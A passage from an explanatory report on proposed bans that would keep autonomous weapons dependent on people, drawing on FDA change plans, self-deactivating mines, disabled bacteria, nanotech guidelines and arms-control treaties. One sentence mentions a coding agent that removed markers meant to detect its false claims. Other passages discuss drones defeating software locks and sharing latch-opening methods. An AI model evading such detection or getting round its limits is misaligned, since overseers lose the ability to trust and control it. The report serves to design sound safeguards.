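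The ban would be harder to accept for a weapon that operates out of contact for weeks, such as a submarine drone. It could not receive updates, so if its approved models stopped working well, its owner would have to bring it back or accept weaker performance. That is a real military disadvantage, but unapproved changes would also go unnoticed for longest in a weapon that nobody can reach.

### Approving changes in advance

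US medical regulators faced a similar problem with software that improves as it gathers data. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In its guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes and the methods for making and testing them, and to assess the changes' benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, but a change outside the plan may need a new application.

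For example, a company with software that finds tumours in scans could plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not cover using the software to diagnose a different disease.

A similar plan for a drone could allow engineers to retrain it to recognise an approved type of tank under new camouflage. Each new version would have to pass 3,000 trials with civilian vehicles without attacking any. The plan would not allow new types of target, a larger search area or a lower confidence threshold. Lawyers would review the plan once, and each update would then need only the tests and a signature. Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon already needs a new senior review only if it falls outside the scope of its earlier approval, and a written plan would make that scope much clearer.

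Small changes can add up. If a plan allowed each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could take a drone from 95% accuracy to 85% without breaking the rule. Testers should compare every version with the one the lawyers originally reviewed. The plan should also have an expiry date.

The comparison with medicine has limits. Hospitals can often check a diagnosis later and report mistakes, whereas an army may never learn whom its drone killed. Enemies, unlike tumours, change their appearance to fool sensors. The FDA is also separate from the companies it regulates, while an army's reviewers usually work for the same government that wants the weapon.

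The FDA's approach can include changes that software makes automatically. Weapons need a stricter rule that requires a person to release each update, even one that falls within the plan. Otherwise, an enemy who learned the plan's limits could try to push the drones towards the worst behaviour the plan allowed, and no one could stop the update before it reached the whole force.

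## Which earlier design rules kept dangerous things dependent on people?

The FDA's plans control software through approvals, but some older rules required dangerous things to stop working when people stopped supplying them. Landmines had to stop working when their batteries ran out, and laboratory bacteria had to starve outside the laboratory. Guidelines for molecular machines, which nobody had built, included restrictions similar to all three bans on autonomous weapons. None of these things could look for a way around its limits, as an advanced weapon might.

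### Landmines that run out of battery

Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of mines over unfenced ground. The CCW's Amended Protocol II, the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), limits how long scattered anti-personnel mines (the kind that a person sets off) stay dangerous. It relies on self-destruction, which blows the mine up automatically, and self-deactivation, which makes it inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion" of a part it needs, such as a battery.

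Under a technical annex, at most 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 mines that only just met this standard, 1,000 would be left after 30 days. Self-deactivation would then have to disable 99% of those by day 120, leaving ten live mines.

The two mechanisms back each other up. If the battery in an electrically triggered mine dies before the mine destroys itself, the trigger stops working too. Software locks on a drone don't back each other up this way, because a single rewrite could remove several of them. The protocol also forbids a self-deactivating mine to carry an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with the mine, if the device could still work after the mine has deactivated. A time limit for drones would need a similar clause, or a drone with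 a dead trigger could still kill the person who picked it up.

The rules are looser for other mines. Soldiers may lay longer-lasting anti-personnel mines by hand if they fence, mark and monitor the area. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need comparable mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the annex gives no figures for them. When states discussed stricter rules in 2006, a United Nations paper listed "active life", the time a mine stays dangerous, among the most controversial issues. States would probably argue just as hard about how many hours a drone may operate without renewal.

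The protocol, which entered into force in December 1998, also let states postpone the reliability standard for existing mines for up to nine years after that date. Belarus made a declaration under this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. States with large stocks of drones would probably ask for a similar delay.

No international inspector tests the mines, and the protocol does not require its parties to let anyone else check the batteries. The protocol had 106 parties in mid-2025, according to United Nations records. They must consult each other about problems and submit annual reports on topics such as the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements. A United Nations group of experts considers questions that arise from the reports.

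### How the mines performed

The best-known field evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, before the protocol existed. The United States used 117,634 mines in Iraq and Kuwait, about three-quarters of them anti-vehicle mines, according to Small Arms Review. The reported failure rate of 0.01% implied about 12 duds in total, but a contractor clearing one of seven battlefield sectors in Kuwait found 1,977. The dud figures come from *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, as summarised by POGO, an American watchdog group. The Department of Defense replied that the auditors' draft contained factual inaccuracies and speculation.

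If the contractor's count is right, at least 1.7% of the mines failed to destroy themselves, about 165 times the expected number. That rate would still be within the protocol's 10% limit. If all seven sectors had contained as many duds as the one the contractor counted, the rate would have been almost 12%, but one sector is a poor basis for that estimate. Most of the mines were also of a type that the 10% limit doesn't cover.

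The count is even weaker evidence about self-deactivation, because a mine with a dead battery still counts as a dud although it no longer works as a mine. The Pentagon has claimed 99.99% reliability for self-destruction and 99.999% for self-deactivation within 120 days, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Gulf War figures cast serious doubt on the self-destruction claim but don't test the one about self-deactivation.

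A former Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that many American officers had said privately they would never use scatterable mines in their area, even ones designed to self-destruct.

Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) argues that clearing self-destructing mines takes as long as clearing ordinary ones, because a deminer can't assume that a mine is dead. It adds that self-destructing mines could endanger civilians more in some ways, since armies scatter them in large numbers. A safety feature can also help justify keeping a weapon. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobby group, criticises the Pentagon for defending anti-personnel mines as "non-persistent". According to a later update to its brief, a Pentagon memo of December 2025 lets commanders use such mines anywhere in the world. A time limit could likewise make drones easier to defend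 politically, and armies might then use more of them.

The protocol's most useful idea for drones is that the exhaustion must be irreversible. An ordinary drone battery doesn't qualify because it can be recharged. But the circuit that detonates a drone's explosive could run only on a sealed, non-rechargeable 1 Wh cell with a constant drain of 14 mW. The cell would be empty after about three days, however often the drone recharged its main battery. After that, a drone that found a charger would be much less dangerous, though it could still fly into someone. The design would fail if the explosive could also go off on impact without electricity.

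### Bacteria that starve outside the laboratory

In 1974 leading biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they could not yet judge the hazards. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could resume behind suitable barriers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, called for both biological and physical barriers. The resulting guidelines involved disabled bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*.

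The best-known of these bacteria was χ1776, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* developed by the American microbiologist Roy Curtiss. It could not make diaminopimelic acid, a chemical it needed for its cell wall, so laboratory staff had to add the chemical to the culture. Without it, the growing cells burst.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) allowed DNA inserted into this class of bacteria to survive outside specially controlled laboratory conditions at a frequency of no more than one in 100 million. The limit applied to the DNA because a dying bacterium can pass genes to a healthy one. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem because a drone could send its targeting software to another machine before its battery runs out.

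A litre of dense bacterial culture contains about a trillion cells, so a spill could leave 10,000 survivors even at the permitted rate of one in 100 million. Designers therefore combined several defects. If a mutation repairs one defect in one cell out of a million, a litre would contain about a million repaired cells. If the strain has a second, independent defect with the same repair rate, only about one cell in the litre would have both repairs.

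A defect is also harder to reverse if designers leave a part out instead of disabling it. A mutation can repair a gene with one damaged letter, but it is very unlikely to recreate a missing gene. Similarly, a software change could reactivate a charging socket that software had switched off, but it could not add a socket to a drone built without one.

Even with these limits, Curtiss found that some cells could survive without diaminopimelic acid because they produced a sticky coating that held them together. He had to remove their ability to make the coating as well. No one had designed the coating to help cells survive this limit, and he discovered that it did only by testing them. Drone designers should expect similar surprises from parts they add for other reasons, such as a landing hook that can also grip a power line.

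An NIH committee approved the strains after reviewing test data. The rules were binding on NIH-funded research and optional for companies, many of which followed them. Jacobstein (2006) noted in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that privately funded researchers voluntarily kept submitting their experiments for review. That cooperation is encouraging, but biologists wanted public trust and had little to gain from a fragile strain escaping, whereas an army gains something from a drone that keeps working without supplies.

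No known outbreak of disease has come from these strains, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. Jacobstein concluded that the rules had achieved their intended effect. The lack of known outbreaks could also mean that most of the experiments were less dangerous than biologists had feared. If so, the weakened bacteria were still a sensible precaution, but we can't tell from their safety record how well their dependence on people would have contained something dangerous.

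### Rules for machines that did not exist

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, drew on the biologists' example. Molecular nanotechnology would build products by controlling individual molecules, and researchers feared machines that could copy themselves from natural materials and spread beyond human control. Participants at a workshop in Monterey, California, drafted safety guidelines in February 1999, and the institute published version 3.7 in June 2000. The institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) called this the first public version and said the technology was decades from full development.

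The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* are stricter about copying than about evolution. Version 3.7 states that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It only discourages mutation outside sealed laboratories and evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system. It lists dependence on an artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" that do not exist in nature, as one example of a built-in safety mechanism. The institute tightened these points in Version 4, which it presented in 2004.

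| Ban on autonomous weapons | Version 3.7 (2000) | Version 4 (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Power ban | Suggests dependence on one artificial fuel | Any replicator must need inputs that are available only where people deliberately provide them |
| Production ban | Forbids replicators that can copy themselves in an uncontrolled environment | Also avoids all use of replicators except in approved, controlled circumstances |
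| Self-modification ban | Discourages evolution, and mutation outside sealed laboratories | Any replicator must be incapable of evolutionary change |

The guidelines therefore contain a rule that closely resembles each ban, although they concern manufacturing machines. They also include programmed termination dates, which are similar to the time limit proposed for the power ban.

Two of their other mechanisms need changes before they would suit a weapon. One is to encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. That protects against accidental mutation, but the machine has to decrypt the blueprint to use it. If it can also encrypt, it could edit the blueprint and re-encrypt it. A digital signature avoids this problem because people keep the secret key.

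The other mechanism makes a machine depend on instructions that people broadcast to it, so it stops copying itself when the broadcasts end. For a drone, each broadcast would need a signed expiry time. Otherwise, the drone could record a broadcast and replay it to itself later.

Compliance was voluntary. Version 4 asked companies to score themselves from 0 to 5 on each of eight guidelines. A company could score zero on both external inputs and evolution and still reach 30 out of 40 with full marks on the rest. Safety limits this important should be separate requirements that a good score elsewhere can't offset.

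Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the nanotechnology company Zyvex was the first corporate supporter of the guidelines. Both men had helped to draft the guidelines and were senior scientists at Zyvex, so its endorsement was hardly independent. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but noted that people could relax them later, as they had relaxed the DNA rules.

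Legislation was less successful. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Jacobstein later wrote that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had made the guidelines hard for people to accept.

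Nobody knows whether the guidelines would have worked, because nobody built the machines. They are a useful list of design ideas, but they don't show that the designs would be reliable. Jacobstein warned that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He also worried that even if a ban were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% of developers could build the dangerous version.

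Later writers shifted their attention from self-copying to supplies. A Foresight Institute post called self-replication a poor test of risk and compared two versions of a tabletop factory. One makes products from chemicals such as acetylene. The other only assembles prefabricated blocks, so it would be easier to design to copy itself, but it can't do anything without blocks made by another factory. For the same reason, a robot that assembles drones from complete kits may be less worrying than one that makes most of the parts itself.

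Ellery and Eiben's *To evolve or not to evolve* proposed several layers of protection for a self-replicating machine on the Moon. One uses centralised mass manufacturing to deny machines the ability to copy themselves. Keeping detonators out of the control of an automated drone plant follows the same principle.

### What changes when the machine can plan

A mine may get past its limits by accident because of a manufacturing fault, and a bacterium may do so by mutating or picking up a gene from another cell. Testers can estimate how often such accidents happen by testing a sample, as they can with a drone that never changes.

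A sample is much less informative about a machine that searches for a way out. Suppose one random change in 100 million would defeat a drone's software lock. A command program that tried 1,000 changes a second in a simulation would take an average of about 28 hours to find it. A program that understood the lock could find it much faster. The coding agent that removed the markers for detecting its false claims found a shortcut of this kind.

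Drones can also share a way around a safeguard. If 10,000 mines meet the protocol's standard, up to ten may stay live, and their faults don't affect the rest. But if one drone in a fleet of 10,000 learns to open the latch on a charging dock and shares the method, the others can use it too, so the failure rate could jump from almost zero to almost 100% within a day. The self-modification ban would make this less likely, but a command program could still send approved drones a new sequence of ordinary movements that opens the latch.

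Limits hold up better when a machine can't get around them just by understanding them. A drone with a perfect description of its own firing circuit may still be unable to replace a sealed cell inside it, because it would need tools, a spare cell and a way to open the casing. People should therefore test a physical limit against both a single drone and everything the whole force can do, including its repair robots.

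It also matters which supply a machine or organism depends on. The Foresight guidelines favoured a fuel that does not exist in nature, and Curtiss chose a chemical that is scarce outside the laboratory. Electricity is common and hard to guard, so a rule that makes drones depend on it will be weakest against a machine that can plan. Detonators and sealed firing cells are much more like the artificial "vitamins", because people can count them and lock them up.

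## How do the bans compare with arms-control treaties that worked or failed?

An army can lock up its own detonators without other countries' agreement, but it is less likely to give up self-charging drones or automatic factories while its enemies keep them. The three bans would therefore probably need a treaty. States have agreed to limit particular weapons since at least 1868, and some of those agreements have lasted much better than others.

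### What makes an agreement last

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the American think tank CNAS, found that arms-control agreements work best when states want restraint and restraint is feasible.

States weigh a weapon's military value against the harm it does, and military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the states that own them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Gas is also useful, since even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most states gave it up anyway, partly because they expected their enemies to use it in return.

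Restraint is feasible if the rule is clear, armed forces can keep to it in war, states can see whether others comply, and few states have to agree. The submarine rules agreed between the world wars failed because navies could not keep to them. They required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, so the submarine had to give up the surprise that protected it.

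CNAS also found that complete bans usually outlast rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. This counts against the three bans, because they would still allow docks with a daily renewal, supervised factories and retraining in a closed environment. Complicated rules have worked in two-state treaties that covered weapons in peacetime, but many states now make drones.

The legal form of past arms-control treaties made little difference to whether they worked. Fear of retaliation mattered more, and that depends on enemies noticing a violation. If secretly breaking a ban gives an army an advantage worth *g*, and getting caught removes that advantage and brings a penalty *c*, then cheating is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*g* > *pc*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught. This is the same as *p* < *g*/(*g* + *c*). If the penalty is four times the advantage, a 20% chance of detection is enough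 to deter cheating. If the two are equal, it takes 50%. For the same penalty, a ban on a very useful ability therefore needs much better checks than a ban on a slightly useful one.

### Blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons or damage optical equipment, even if those lasers sometimes blind someone by accident.

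The protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspections and does not ban production. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), described the negotiations in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria proposed that parties should at least consult each other about compliance problems, but negotiators ran out of time for that as well.

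The negotiators of the ban on blinding lasers spent much of their time on the word "specifically". The American draft covered lasers "specifically designed" to blind. France took this to mean lasers with no other purpose, while the United States said it included lasers with several purposes. The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word, and the final text covers lasers that blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The ban on machines building other machines unsupervised has a similar problem with "supervision". Its text has to define the word, or each state will choose its own meaning.

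The blinding-laser protocol's record looks good but is hard to confirm. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, wrote that no party had violated it and no state had used such lasers in war. But the Washington Free Beacon, an American news site, reported that China's official military newspaper had described the country's own "blinding laser weapons". DSIAC's *Russia Reportedly Tests Prohibited Blinding Laser Weaponry in Donbas* (2018) reported that Ukraine had accused Russian-backed forces of injuring at least six servicemen's eyes with lasers from 2016 onwards. No independent body had confirmed the claim.

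Three of the injured Ukrainians were looking through binoculars or monoculars, which concentrate laser light. The protocol's definition covers only lasers designed to blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses, so a weapon that is dangerous only through binoculars may fall outside it. Doswald-Beck argued that deliberately blinding someone through binoculars could not count as accidental. The protocol created no body to settle the question. It has been in force since July 1998, and the United Nations treaty record (*Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, 1995) lists 109 parties.

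### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work with them for peaceful purposes. It has 189 parties and no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

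The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the programme until 1992. Talks on adding inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. States are still discussing how to strengthen the treaty, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says the treaty faces "a defining test" as biology advances.

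The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists according to their history as weapons and their civilian uses. A state may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest list, and only for purposes such as medicine and protection. Governments must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and an international organisation inspects the plants.

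By July 2023, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The treaty has done less well against states that lie. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. *Ukrainian officer*, an article by the news agency Report, cites an officer who said Russian forces had used toxic agents about 11,000 times, causing nearly 3,000 cases of exposure and injury. That count comes from one side in the war, and the use he described as confirmed involved tear gas, which the treaty forbids in war but lets police use. Any party can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

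Fear of losing control helped motivate both treaties. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* quotes a 1969 report by the UN Secretary-General, which warned that armies could control such agents in the air only as well as they could predict the weather. The three bans are based on the same fear, because a drone force that recharges and multiplies could, like an epidemic, harm the people who released it.

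### Missiles and missile defences

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. Governments were mainly worried about the warheads, but range was easier to check. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors watching. One banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked like the permitted SS-25 from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that no comparable measurement exists for AI.

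Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile and withdrew in 2019. Russia denied the accusation. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the banned missiles. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its own promise not to deploy them. New START, which limited the two countries' nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

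The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each side's defences against long-range missiles, eventually to one site with 100 interceptors. Each government used satellites and other intelligence to check whether the other was complying. American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited it. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. The checks had worked, but the United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against other countries' missiles.

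One clause of the ABM Treaty is similar to the three bans. It forbade automatic or semi-automatic systems for quickly reloading a launcher, in order to protect the treaty's limit on the number of launchers, since one that reloads in minutes can do the work of several. The clause had nothing to do with human control, but it is a precedent for letting armies keep a weapon while forbidding the machinery that resupplies it.

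### Landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they must report on their progress every year. The treaty has no routine inspections. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

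The landmine ban looks simple because its drafters put the exceptions in the definitions, which leave out mines that a soldier detonates by remote control and mines designed for vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, suggests an equally narrow treaty on autonomous weapons, so that major powers could keep the weapons they are most afraid to lose.

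After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, five of its neighbours left the Mine Ban Treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. They had complied for years and left because the invasion convinced them that they might need mines, not because anyone had found a flaw in the treaty's rules.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. A treaty containing the three bans should copy the wartime clause, though it would not stop a state from leaving before a war. An army that leaves the mine treaty needs time to rebuild its stock, whereas one that left a self-modification ban could turn on online learning the same day if it had kept the software ready.

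### Which precedent fits which ban?

The power ban most resembles the INF Treaty because both limit something outsiders can see. CNAS suggests restricting physical features such as size, power and endurance, which are harder to change than software. A solar panel or a sail identifies a banned weapon as well as a missile's range does. But soldiers can strap a panel to a drone in minutes, far faster than anyone can rebuild a missile. Solar panels and chargers also have many civilian uses, unlike a missile that flies 2,000 km. The resemblance is weaker still for a daily time limit, which depends on a small circuit inside the weapon.

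The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best model for the production ban. States could declare plants that can arm drones automatically and agree on how many drones a plant may arm per approval. Brookings proposes sorting autonomous weapons into tiers by risk, much as the convention lists chemicals. Drafters could sort plants in a similar way, with few restrictions on making airframes and strict ones on fitting warheads.

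The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons themselves, so inspectors who find a shell filled with sarin have found a violation. The production ban would allow the drones and forbid only making them without human supervision. A captured drone would not show whether a person had approved its production, and a plant's operators could bring in supervisors on the day of an inspection.

The self-modification ban most resembles the Biological Weapons Convention. Both allow research that could be misused, and the work they forbid can take place in an ordinary laboratory. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed officially secret for about two decades despite its size, and a team working on online learning could be far smaller. The programme's anthrax leak left victims whom doctors could examine, but a changed parameter might leave no trace outside the weapon. CNAS adds that a state could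 update its software after inspectors had left, much faster than it could build missiles.

If the chance of detection is close to zero, the earlier formula implies that a ban will last only if breaking it brings almost no advantage. That may be true of self-modification, because an army that lets its drones rewrite themselves can no longer be sure what they will attack, and its own soldiers are nearest to them. The self-modification ban therefore depends less on trust between enemies than on each army's concern for its own safety. Armies would have a strong reason to break it if self-modifying weapons became both reliable and much better than the alternatives.

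The table applies the tests to the treaties and the proposed bans. The entries on military value are judgments, and a state's view of that value can change with its neighbours' behaviour.

| Treaty or ban | Clear line | Military value | Ease of checking | Civilian use | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Mostly clear, but disputed for binoculars | Low, because other lasers remain legal | Hard before use | Wide for lasers in general | Just before large-scale production |
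| Biological weapons | Clear on purpose, blurred in research | Low for most armies | Very hard | Wide | After states had built stockpiles |
| Chemical weapons | Clear | Moderate | Good at declared plants | Wide | After use in war |
| INF missiles | Very clear | High | Good while inspections lasted | None | After deployment |
| ABM defences | Clear on numbers | High, and rising by 2002 | Good by satellite | Little | Early in deployment |
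| Landmines | Clear once defined | Moderate, higher near Russia | Hard for hidden stocks | Very little | After very wide use |
| Power ban | Clear for panels, less so for docks | Low for ambush drones, high for patrol boats | Good for panels, poor for timers | Wide | As the first examples appear |
| Production ban | Depends on the meaning of "supervision" | High in a long war | Moderate at large plants, poor at workshops | Very wide | Before fully unattended weapons plants |
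| Self-modification ban | Clear if it names parameters and limits | Uncertain | Very hard | Wide | Before known wide use |

The power ban does best, at least for small drones that wait in ambush. The production ban would need inspections that armies may find intrusive. The self-modification ban is the hardest to check, so it makes sense to negotiate it separately so that it doesn't delay the other two.

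### Is it easier to ban a weapon before it exists?

Armies give up very little under a ban on a future weapon, because no unit depends on the weapon yet and no officers have built careers around it. In 2015, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argued that the laser protocol showed such bans could work, and recommended the same approach for fully autonomous weapons.

The usual reply is that states accept early bans mainly on weapons they do not want. Much evidence supports this. Bans on putting weapons on the Moon or in Antarctica have held, but CNAS notes that such weapons had little military value. Armies could also do without blinding lasers because they could still use lasers to aim and to dazzle enemies temporarily.

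But there was some interest in blinding lasers. In January 1995, an American delegate said that the problems a ban would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. That spring, a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. On 31 August, the United States approved a contract for 50 prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres), Human Rights Watch reported. The next day, the Secretary of Defense announced that he supported a ban.

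Campaigning helped change the American position. Human Rights Watch had published its research on the laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. Armies also had a selfish reason to agree. Experts expected the lasers to cost no more than a rifle, so rich countries could not have kept them to themselves for long. Similarly, an army that introduces cheap drones that recharge themselves today may face them in a few years.

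States will sometimes give up a weapon they want if they have a good substitute and expect their enemies to get the weapon too. The power ban on ambush drones passes that test because an ordinary battery lasts as long as operators usually need. The self-modification ban passes as long as retraining at a base keeps up with the enemy's jamming. The production ban passes if approving each batch doesn't slow the factory. The power ban fails for armed boats that stay at sea for months, because they have no equally good substitute for obtaining their own power.

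A ban can also be proposed too early. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed a rule on laser weapons in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction and ignored it. Doswald-Beck thought the 1995 plans to sell them helped the negotiations by ending this indifference. The best moment may be when a weapon is real enough to worry diplomats but few armies own it. Solar-powered ambush drones have probably reached that point. A factory that makes and arms drones with nobody in charge has not, and many diplomats would probably dismiss it as science fiction, as most governments did with lasers in 1986.

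Drafting early is risky too, since nobody knows how the technology will develop. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas but left out canisters, a gap Germany used in the First World War. CNAS therefore recommends that early bans describe a weapon's purpose and avoid technical details. A rule against "solar panels" would miss a drone that draws power from overhead lines, but a rule against using energy that people have not supplied would cover both.

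Just Security raised a related objection to the laser protocol, that a ban on one technology can rest on assumptions that become outdated. For example, the ICRC had argued that blinded soldiers could never recover, but treatments for blindness have improved. The three bans would face the same problem if engineers found a reliable way to prove that a self-modifying weapon stays within its limits. A review every five years would let states relax a rule that had lost its purpose.

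### How much can drafters borrow?

Human Rights Watch argued in 2020 that negotiators can take tested wording for most of what they need from earlier treaties. It was discussing a treaty on human control, but the argument also applies to the three bans. The chemical and biological treaties have clauses that protect peaceful uses, which the bans would need for delivery drones and civilian factories. Several treaties forbid a weapon "under any circumstances", so that the rule also covers police work and peacetime. The laser protocol's phrase "one of their combat functions" would stop an army from claiming that a charging arm was for maintenance.

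Borrowing wording from earlier treaties saves time, but it doesn't make states want a ban. Crootof combined her own research with a similar study by the legal scholar Sean Watts and listed twelve factors that help a ban succeed. They include a weapon that is not very effective, other ways to do the same job, a narrow and clear rule, and violations that others can identify. She found that only one, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons were already in use, were uniquely effective where humans react too slowly, and had no agreed definition. In her view they were more like submarines and crossbows, which states had failed to ban.

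The three bans do better on some of Crootof's factors because they restrict less. Armies could keep the fast defensive guns they value most, such as those on ships, which don't need solar panels, factories or online learning. They could also charge, build and update weapons in other ways, and few armies, if any, depend on the forbidden abilities today. But violations would still be hard to identify. The bans would also lose the one advantage Crootof found, because campaigners have spent more than a decade on the question of who decides to attack, and there is no comparable movement about how drones get their electricity.

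Crootof thought states might regulate weapons they would not ban. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reached a similar view from the history of landmines, and considered the CCW's 1996 rules on mines a better model than the complete ban of 1997. The three bans fit that approach, since they would leave autonomous weapons legal but restrict how they are built and supplied. The landmine withdrawals strengthen the case for it, because a country that feels threatened has less reason to leave a treaty that lets it keep the weapon.

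## How could anyone check compliance?

A treaty that lets armies keep their autonomous weapons is hard to check, because finding one does not prove a violation. Inspectors must also work out how the weapon gets its power, who approved its production and whether its software has changed. The power source is the easiest of these to check, and the software is the hardest.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) studied 128 arms-control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

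### How quickly inspectors must find a breach

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a practical standard set by the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze. Inspectors must detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheat its benefit, but they don't have to catch every violation. The time inspectors have therefore depends on how fast a state could "break out", meaning go from compliance to a useful force of banned weapons.

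Suppose inspectors visit a base on 12 random days a year. If breaking the ban takes 60 days of visible work, the chance that at least one visit falls in that period is 1 − (305/365)¹², or 88%. If it takes one day, the chance is 3%. Occasional visits can catch slow breaches, but catching fast ones requires constant monitoring or a design that slows them down.

### Power equipment shows on the machine

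Inspectors would check the power ban by looking for solar panels, sails, hooks that could grip a power line and contacts that fit a charging dock. They could test the daily time limit by withholding renewal from a few weapons they choose and confirming after 24 hours that the triggers no longer work. A dock's electricity meter would show whether the dock had charged drones on days when nobody renewed its permission.

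A solar panel breaks the ban only if the drone chooses its own targets, which depends on its software. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for clues in drones that crash or get shot down. A drone that can't receive commands probably operated autonomously. He also considers the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because an ordinary processor may be enough to make a small drone autonomous. That caution seems right for ambush drones, which can be small and cheap.

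A simpler rule would forbid energy harvesting on all small armed drones, including those a person flies. Inspectors could then treat any solar panel on such a drone as a breach. Armies would lose the panels they now fit to some piloted drones, but boats whose operators approve every shot could keep their sails.

Someone trying to cheat could store panels in a warehouse, hide a wireless charging coil inside an airframe or build a secret override into the timer. Inspectors would have to take some weapons apart to find the coil or the override. Stored panels are harder to object to because they have so many civilian uses. At ten minutes per drone, 100 soldiers could fit panels to 10,000 drones in about 17 hours, far too fast for inspectors who visit monthly to catch them.

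Even so, the other side would probably discover this soon after the drones went into use, as Ukrainians did in 2025 when they found solar panels on Russian drones. The advantage of solar ambush drones also builds over weeks of waiting, which leaves some time to respond. Converting boats or large aircraft would take longer and be easier to spot.

### Factories leave records

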